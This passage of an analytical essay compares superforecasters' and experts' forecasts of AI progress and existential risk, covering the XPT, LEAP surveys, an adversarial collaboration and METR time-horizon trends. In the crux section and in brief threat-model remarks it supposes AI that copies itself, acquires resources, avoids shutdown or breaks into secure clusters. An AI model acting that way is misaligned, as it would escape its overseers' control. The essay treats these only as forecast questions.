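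Worried people could also do badly on this measure without being bad forecasters, simply by assuming that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the group's median is 2%. Someone whose own estimate is 3% might guess that the median is 3%, while someone whose estimate is 50% might guess 20%. The second guess is much worse, whatever the true risk is. A probability can't go below zero, so the people furthest from a median of 2% will nearly all have high estimates. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it.

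Superforecasters were better than experts at this task, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, which could explain their advantage.

Still, some evidence suggests that people who predict others well also predict short-run events well, so the result was a reasonable hint when nothing better was available. The 2025 comparison used actual outcomes and did not reproduce the link with lower risk estimates.

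### How much a near-zero correlation can rule out

A noisy measure of skill hides real relationships. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them rather than from luck. If the risk estimates themselves contain no noise, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

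Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and the XPT's accuracy measure has a reliability of 0.2. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The expected observed correlation is then

0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13

The margin of error for 169 people is about 1.96 / √169, or 0.15. The expected correlation is inside it, so a real and moderately strong relationship would usually have looked like nothing. Here is how the chance of finding a significant result depends on the assumed reliability, keeping the true correlation at 0.3:

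| Assumed reliability | Expected observed correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 70% |
| 0.65 | 0.24 | 89% |

The last row uses the year-to-year correlation in accuracy from the Good Judgment Project as a rough measure of reliability. Reliability in the XPT was probably a good deal lower. Good Judgment's forecasters answered far more questions, while XPT participants had to answer only a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, many of which have yet to resolve. Several of the resolved questions were about unlikely events on which nearly everyone did well, and the outcomes of the AI questions tended to be correlated.

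Two other problems make the test weaker than it looks in the table. Estimates of extinction risk are noisy too, since answers differed depending on whether people were asked for odds or percentages, and this noise shrinks the observed correlation further. If many participants had too few scored forecasts to be included, the margin of error would also be larger than 0.15. With 100 people, it would be about 0.2.

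The near-zero correlations for several different risks are closer to one test repeated than to several separate tests, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

The null result is evidence against a strong relationship, but only weak evidence that there is no link at all. With a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as about 0.22 on average, which is outside the margin of error. It is therefore unlikely that the best short-run forecasters mostly hold one view of long-run risk and the worst mostly hold the other.

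A better test would need more people or more questions. On the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would require about 430 participants. Alternatively, if 38 questions give a reliability of 0.2, about 280 questions of the same kind would raise it to 0.65. The XPT's next batch, in 2030, will have fewer questions than that, but it will let the institute test whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead have different views on existential risk, which is somewhat closer to the question that matters.

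A clear correlation would show which way accurate short-run forecasters lean, but it would not settle whom to believe, because skill at forecasting two years ahead may not help with forecasting 80 years ahead.

### Do the AI misses discredit the low estimates?

Without a useful correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run AI risk, people have to judge the superforecasters' risk estimates by other evidence, most obviously how far they underestimated AI progress. If they thought extinction was unlikely because they thought powerful AI was far off, their estimates should rise now that it looks closer.

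A survey after the XPT makes it possible to estimate by how much. It asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts of extinction caused by AI:

| Median | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

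If AI can cause extinction only when AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' two answers imply about a 22% chance of that happening (0.225 / 1). By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters were much less doubtful. Their 80% chance that most of the panel would recognize AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if so, implies a 40% chance by 2047 alone. Keeping the 1% from the survey and putting the chance of AGI by 2070 at 60% gives

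0.60 × 1% = 0.6%

That is almost three times the original estimate. But even if AGI were certain, the estimate would rise to only 1%, which is half the AI experts' original estimate and a sixth of their estimate assuming AGI arrived.

This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people and two definitions of AGI, and because the follow-up question did not require AI to be the cause of extinction. But it suggests that most of the disagreement is about what would happen after AGI arrived, and that correcting the superforecasters' timelines would remove only a small part of it.

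Other XPT forecasts fit this pattern. Superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2060, and experts expected one in 2046, both well within the century. They disagreed much more about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. AI experts gave that a 25% chance, and superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%.

The arguments about extinction were also about more than how capable AI would become. Hadshar reports that some teams stressed how hard it would be to kill almost everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little to gain by hunting them down. Others expected governments and armed forces to resist. People on the other side thought humans would hand over control of important systems because it was efficient, or that an AI might release an engineered pathogen. A record score on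 a mathematics benchmark does little to resolve these disagreements, and some of them are about how states behave in a crisis, which is the subject superforecasters became known for forecasting.

The speed of AI progress does affect the risk, though. Governments have less time to respond if AI improves quickly, and a forecaster who was wrong about the speed may also have been wrong to expect governments to respond in time. The misses are a good reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates, but not to replace them with the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate project that brought skeptical and worried forecasters together. Their initial estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 were even further apart, at 0.12% for the skeptical group and 20% for the worried group.

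### Forecasts of harm in 2026

In LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents forecast smaller disasters as well as global ones. One question was how likely AI was to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

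Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a major harm event by 2050, so their low estimates of extinction risk don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. Both groups most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If such an event occurs, both gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying that 50% by each group's median probability for 2050 gives superforecasters about a 35% chance of a major harm event by 2035 and experts about 31%.

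Agreement about events of this size is weak evidence of agreement about global catastrophe. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, at least 16 million times the threshold of 50 deaths. In the XPT, too, the two groups were closer on catastrophe than on extinction, so their disagreement seems to grow with the size of the disaster.

The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe on the XPT's scale. It described one future in which AI was only a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median probabilities:

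| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming either scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The LEAP experts' median estimate for 2100 rose from 2% in the slow scenario to 10% in the rapid one. The 10% was still below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without being told to assume rapid progress, and the 2% was about the same as the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. Expert estimates of AI risk depend a lot on which experts researchers ask. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, while the XPT's 12% comes from a small group of AI specialists in a tournament where many experts had ties to effective altruism.

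Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than LEAP's experts do. The institute's summary of the survey gives median estimates of catastrophe risk only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have also raised their 2022 estimate of 2.13%.

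## The experiment that brought AI-risk sceptics and worriers together

Some readers of the XPT's results thought its superforecasters and experts had disagreed about AI because they had hardly discussed it. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Its participants learned to explain each other's arguments but still disagreed almost as much as before.

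### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven of its 22 participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The researchers chose these sceptics for their well-argued forecasts and cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

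The other 11 formed the concerned group, whose members the researchers expected to put the risk above 10%. Recruitment for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Several also had strong public forecasting records, so the study didn't cleanly compare forecasting skill with subject knowledge.

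Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also had essays on AI risk to read, and in three group sessions most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. These were the answers:

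| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing the policy response, and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

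People in projects like this often keep their original views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The 2023 participants also had little new evidence to respond to, apart from the news.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's version of the other side's case closely matched what that side wrote. In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding didn't cause the dispute, but in their conclusion they call it strong. Moderate seems right, because people can summarize an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

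### Searching for cruxes

In this study, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, looking mainly for questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising ones and about an hour on each of four.

For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the long-run risk if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated what each person's risk estimate would have to be if the answer was "no".

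They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If learning the answer moves someone's estimate from p to q, the size of the move is

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much the person can expect their logarithmic score to improve by switching to q, if q is right. The value of information is the average of D for "yes" and D for "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

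Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0536 for "yes" and 0.0025 for "no", so the value of information is

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.013

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244 to this person, so the question is worth about 5% as much as certainty.

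The median concerned participant's own best crux was worth 5.3% as much as a perfect answer, and the median skeptic's was worth 9.5%. These figures are probably too high, because picking the highest of more than 30 rough forecasts also tends to pick out mistakes. No single question resolving by 2030 was worth more than 2.4% to the median member of either group.

Here are some of the questions, with each group's median probability of a "yes" and its median estimate of existential risk if that happens:

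| By 2030 | Chance of "yes", concerned | Chance of "yes", skeptics | Risk if "yes", concerned | Risk if "yes", skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The XPT's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
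| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Both groups would learn most if people they already trusted changed their minds. For the skeptics these were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, rather than simply follow the crowd. But of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their estimates at all.

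Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of either group saw no value in knowing whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year or whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

### One crux worked through

For all 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the researchers also measured how far an answer would bring their views together. The best question was the one about evaluators, which referred to METR by its old name, ARC Evals. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it was the best crux for 49 pairs.

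For the typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the estimates of existential risk were:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought a "yes" 15% likely and Yael thought it 31.5% likely. The researchers combined the two by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap after the answer is then

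0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

So the best crux closes about one point of a 22.7-point gap. The study reports a slightly higher figure, 1.2 points (5.35%), because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applies that percentage to the gap in points.

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart. They converge on average only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael. And by Yael's own probabilities they don't converge at all, since

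0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 ≈ 22.7

A consistent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to move in a known direction. The expected convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is less likely.

A crux could in principle resolve much more of a disagreement than this. If two people agreed that catastrophe was very likely after some event and very unlikely without it, and disagreed only about whether the event would happen, finding out would close nearly the whole gap between them. Nobody in the study found a question like that. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030 or how to interpret the same events.

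Even the best crux was open to interpretation. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would be reassuring, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that avoiding shutdown could mean starting a new copy when someone deletes the old one, or something far harder, such as breaking into secure computing clusters. People with different views of AI may have pictured different events.

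### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 121 pairs come from only 22 people, and the rankings of most questions could easily be due to chance. The researchers also selected participants for their disagreement, which excluded any superforecaster who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% or more. The medians therefore don't indicate what superforecasters or AI specialists in general believe.

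The conditional forecasts were unstable too. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier or more damaging than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if such disasters happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% in the one-hour version, so the same events had gone from raising concern to lowering it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants had also said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some lowered them that spring because of the attention AI was getting from policymakers.

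The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Nobody asked participants how they would react if several surprising things happened together, so everything they learn by 2030 could change their views much more.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics expected important tasks to remain for people, and thought that AI would be slow to master physical work and that companies or governments might choose not to deploy it widely. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

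The groups came closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of disasters over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
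| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median.)

Many skeptics therefore still took the risk from AI seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups' totals were similar, but they disagreed about which disasters to expect. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance to AI intentionally causing extinction, while the skeptics gave it 0.02%. The skeptics were more worried about people misusing AI in ways that badly reduced well-being, giving this a 4% chance against the concerned group's 2%. There is also no track record for forecasts a thousand years ahead.

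One reader of Hadshar's summary objected to the focus on extinction, which the reader thought perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The study allows a partial check, because it also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The ratio is smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the disagreement is still very large.

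### Who has to prove what

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

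One concerned participant, called Teshi in the study, described how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, so most of the difference comes from the choice of list.

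The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the large animals that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues drew these conclusions from what participants wrote and said, and did not test them separately. They don't know why people prefer one way of reasoning to the other.

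### The cruxes so far

At least one crux appears to have resolved. The list of famous mathematics problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 should count as a "yes", although the study left the formal decision to a panel at Open Philanthropy. The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the skeptics were closer on this question about AI capabilities. By the participants' own forecasts, though, a "yes" should hardly change their estimates of existential risk. The concerned group's median estimate after a "yes" was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, the same as their medians at the end of the study.

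Another question was whether AI will forecast better in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the skeptics at 19%. AI is probably on par with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which makes a "yes" look more likely, though the ten in this question would forecast as a team. Both groups also gave a 5% chance that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem at the start of 2030. That share was still below 1% at the end of 2025.

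Most of the other questions can stay open until 2030. It is also hard to tell whether the participants have changed their minds since 2023, because the study gave them aliases and outsiders can't match their public statements to their forecasts.

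## Status-quo anchoring, reference classes and fast trends

The skeptics in the 2023 study, most of them superforecasters, assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption helps with most questions about governments and wars, and it partly explains why superforecasters expected too little of AI. But where superforecasters' reasoning about AI is public, they mostly expected trends to continue at a moderate pace, not to see no change at all, and LEAP's experts expected much the same.

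### Why expecting little change pays

Suppose leaders of a certain kind stay in office for five years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. The chance that one leaves in the next 100 days is about 5%. A newspaper reader in a week of scandals might say 30%. If the scandals make no difference, the reader can expect a Brier score of 0.11. Someone who always forecasts 0% can expect 0.05, almost as good as the 0.0475 of someone who knows the exact odds. A superforecaster can start near 5% and move only for good evidence, which improves scores a lot in a tournament where most questions resolve "no".

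Anchoring on the status quo stops helping when the horizon is long compared with the usual time between changes. The same leader has an 86% chance of leaving within ten years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions but may be a bad one for longer-term questions. Forecasters also have few chances to unlearn the rule, because longer-term questions take years to resolve. For AI benchmarks, where a new record can come every few months, even one year is a long horizon.

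### What stays the same?

When something is growing, "things stay as they are" can mean that its level, its yearly gain or its growth rate stays the same. These assumptions lead to very different forecasts.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 30% in a year. A forecaster who expects no change would predict 30% for next year, and one who expects another 20-point gain would predict 50%. A third might expect the odds (the ratio of successes to failures) to grow by the same factor again. The odds rose from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9, so another such rise would take them to 81/49, which is a score of about 62%.

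That last method assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises at a steady rate. It suits test scores because it gives an S-shaped curve that never passes 100%. At the same rate, the score would reach 86% after one more year and 96% after two.

Todd says he made this mistake himself. He had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, doubling a score of 2% is as big a step as doubling a score of 10%. In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to about 18%. He says he had corrected it by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

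Time horizons have no ceiling, so the choice there is between growth rates. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, and superforecasters' median for the end of December was 3.5 hours. That implies 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one about every seven months. The table compares their forecast with the rates that METR (2026) published in January and those that two of the *AI 2027* writers adopted at the start of April, as the AI Futures Project reports:

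| Assumption | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 1.5 hours |
| Superforecasters' median | 7 months | 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend over the whole series | 196.5 days | 3.7 hours |
| Lifland's estimate | 4.5 months | 5.5 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.8 hours |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 4 months | 6.4 hours |

(METR's two rates are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.)

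The superforecasters' median was therefore close to an exponential extrapolation of METR's whole series, which begins in 2019. They expected the horizon to more than double in eight months. If their forecast proves far too low, they will have erred by relying on the long-run growth rate instead of the recent one. METR had published both rates almost three months before the survey.

### The wrong reference class

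People underestimated AI's chances of solving a Millennium Prize Problem partly because they relied on base rates. Many LEAP panelists reasoned from one solution in the 25 years since the prizes were created in 2000. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps run LEAP, objected to that figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, because the problems had been around for roughly 100 years on average.

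One solution every 25 years gives about a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030. One solution from seven problems observed for a century each, with six problems left, gives about 4%. But Mayland's reference class is biased too, because the list contains only problems that were still unsolved in 2000. Mathematicians had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, after more than 350 years, so it wasn't on the list. Both base rates also describe people working without much help from AI, which was about to change.

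Mayland moved beyond the base rate and gave AI a 40% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a problem by 2030, about double the medians of both experts and superforecasters. The biggest influence on him was a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that a solution might be a year and a half away. He was also wary of assuming that what people find hard must be hard for machines. His forecast for 2027 was only 2% because of the Clay Institute's two-year waiting period, not because he thought the mathematics was out of reach.

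Some XPT teams used a different reference class, past forecasts of advanced AI. Hadshar reports that the teams considered those forecasts poor. Early predictions of human-level AI had failed for decades. But that record is more useful for deciding how far to trust confident dates for human-level AI than for predicting next year's score on a benchmark with a measured trend.

### A trend cut short

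LEAP's spring 2026 answers suggest that many forecasters accepted that a trend existed but expected it to slow soon. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours, and their median year for reaching eight hours was 2028. Going from 3.5 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings. Over one to two years, that implies a doubling time of about 10 to 20 months, up from seven.

The experts' medians imply a sharper slowdown. They rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, or one doubling every 29 to 39 months. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two questions, which may come from different people. Still, METR's page on time horizons, last updated in May 2026, reports no sign of growth slowing. If forecasters predicted a slowdown mainly out of a habit learned from geopolitical tournaments, the superforecasters should have predicted a sharper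 one than the experts did, but they predicted a milder one.

The XPT fits the explanation better. Its superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI experiments to grow much more slowly than Epoch expected, and one argument for low forecasts was that costs had recently been stable.

People who follow AI closely have made a milder version of the same mistake. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Ajeya Cotra hedged similarly in January 2026, forecasting a 24-hour time horizon by December, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative, though the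 confidence interval on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Outcomes that sound strange

A good forecaster has to ignore a lot of exaggeration. Mayland describes part of the job as being a "bullshit filter", because nobody can know every subject. This skepticism usually helps, since most startling predictions by people with something to sell don't come true on time.

It can also remove correct forecasts. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made in 2026, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Nardo thinks AI watchers got ahead by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the result sounded like science fiction. A measured trend deserves more trust than a chief executive's remark, even when both point to the same odd conclusion.

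Marcus isn't a superforecaster, though, and Mayland gave the DeepMind statement more weight than the rest of the panel seems to have. It is plausible that superforecasters dismiss strange outcomes too readily, but there is almost no direct evidence that they do so when forecasting AI capabilities.

### Experiments on exponential growth

People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people rapidly growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to estimate later values. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give estimates below 10% of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growth improved their estimates.

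For example, each number in the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is about 2.7 times the last. Five steps later, the series reaches roughly 22,000. Someone who keeps adding the last increase of 93 gets 613, less than 3% of that figure.

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found a related error in survey data on American households in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). People generally underestimated the interest rate implied by a set of loan repayments. If someone borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year, the annual rate is about 35%, not the 20% that seems obvious, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers controlled for many other differences.

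In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff paid people for accurate answers and estimated that about a third of a representative US sample ignored compounding altogether. Showing people a graph did not fix the error. In a study from March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans pictured the growth of coronavirus cases as a straight line, but instructions to avoid this error raised their estimates.

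None of these experiments tested superforecasters, who are much more used to numbers than the average person. Their time-horizon forecast implies a seven-month doubling time, which a failure to compound does not easily explain. The bias better explains the low forecasts of people who extend a curve by eye.

Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he assumed this share would double every year, which gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, which implies tripling every year. He thought they had given too little weight to regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city. Neither date has arrived, so nobody knows yet whose growth rate was more accurate.

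His method also included imagining that he had been wrong and asking why. On the Millennium question, he concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it. That belief is a reason to raise the forecast until the two errors seem equally likely.

He is only one person, and he works on the panel. Hadshar's summary of the XPT arguments combines all the teams, so it can't show whether superforecasters used base rates or assumed slow change more often than experts did. So there is little direct evidence that geopolitical habits caused the AI misses. Most of the case is an inference from forecasts that turned out too low.

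### Trends do bend

Extrapolating the trend would not have reliably corrected the forecasts. On MATH, extending the rise in log-odds up to June 2022 gives 89% for June 2023, and the straight line gives 85%. The actual score was 69.6%. Steinhardt came closer by assuming that progress would slow.

Trend forecasts for FrontierMath depend heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 scored 24% in December 2024, and the best score a year later was 40.7%. Extending that trend in log-odds gives about 60% for the end of 2026, far below the 94% that AI had reached by September. Starting instead from the 2% record of November 2024, a few weeks before o3, the same method gives about 95%. Both starting points are defensible, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which would give the better forecast.

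AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the S-curve flattened early. Some argued that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and that AI companies would tune their models for the benchmark. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right, but the median forecast was still about seven points too high. The benchmark's ceiling doesn't obviously explain the shortfall, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

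Expecting rapid change in general did not make people more accurate either. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were about as accurate as those who expected this later, and if anything slightly less so.

In the XPT, the no-change rule and trend extrapolation were competitive with individual forecasters, so the tournament does not support replacing simple rules with bolder judgment.

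The time-horizon trend has its own uncertainties. Fithian finds that increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' 50% horizons rose through much of the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have made the trend since 2023 look faster than the underlying progress. This can't fully explain the fast growth, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to errors in the human completion times, but could not test whether more skilled people had done METR's harder tasks, which would distort the estimate.

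An analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute describes two opposite temptations for forecasters in Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*: trusting their preconceptions too much, and putting too much faith in clever models that leave little room for judgment. Rejecting a trend because it sounds absurd is the first mistake, and extending it for ten years because the line fits well may be the second.

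### Kokotajlo's case for extrapolating further

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks even the recent trend understates the pace of progress. In April 2026 he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four because METR's new set of tasks had shown a faster trend, recent models had stayed on it, and his own group's analysis of the data supported it. According to the AI Futures Project, he and Lifland call the METR trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. They also cited the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents, which doesn't depend on METR's tasks.

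His median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. He thought reaching that point would require an 80% time horizon of about one year, down from his earlier estimate of three years.

A steady four-month doubling time does not get there by mid-2028. Counting a year as 2,000 working hours, the horizon has to double about 10.4 times from 1.5 hours, which would take until the autumn of 2029. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total is then

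4 × (1 − 0.9^10.4) / 0.1 ≈ 27 months

which brings the date forward to the middle of 2028. This is an illustration rather than his actual model, but his forecast does require growth to speed up.

There are two main reasons to expect that. First, AI could do more and more of the research that improves AI. Second, a system that can manage a six-month project may need few new skills to manage a one-year project, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That estimate is uncertain, but it is evidence for the first reason.

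In METR's own comparison of curves, an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The data since then may look different, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have revised their views too much because of the Anthropic result. He argues that extra computing power for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. He also distinguishes automating AI research from matching top experts at nearly all mental work. The latter may need data from other fields that faster AI research can't supply. He considers reaching that broader level by the end of 2027 unlikely, and reports that the AI Futures Project put the chance at between 35% and 65%.

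Kokotajlo's advice is therefore strongest for coding and research tasks over the next year or so, where METR's measurements apply directly. His longer forecasts also depend on how far the acceleration goes and whether it spreads to other work, and the past trend can't establish either.

### Is there an anomaly at all?

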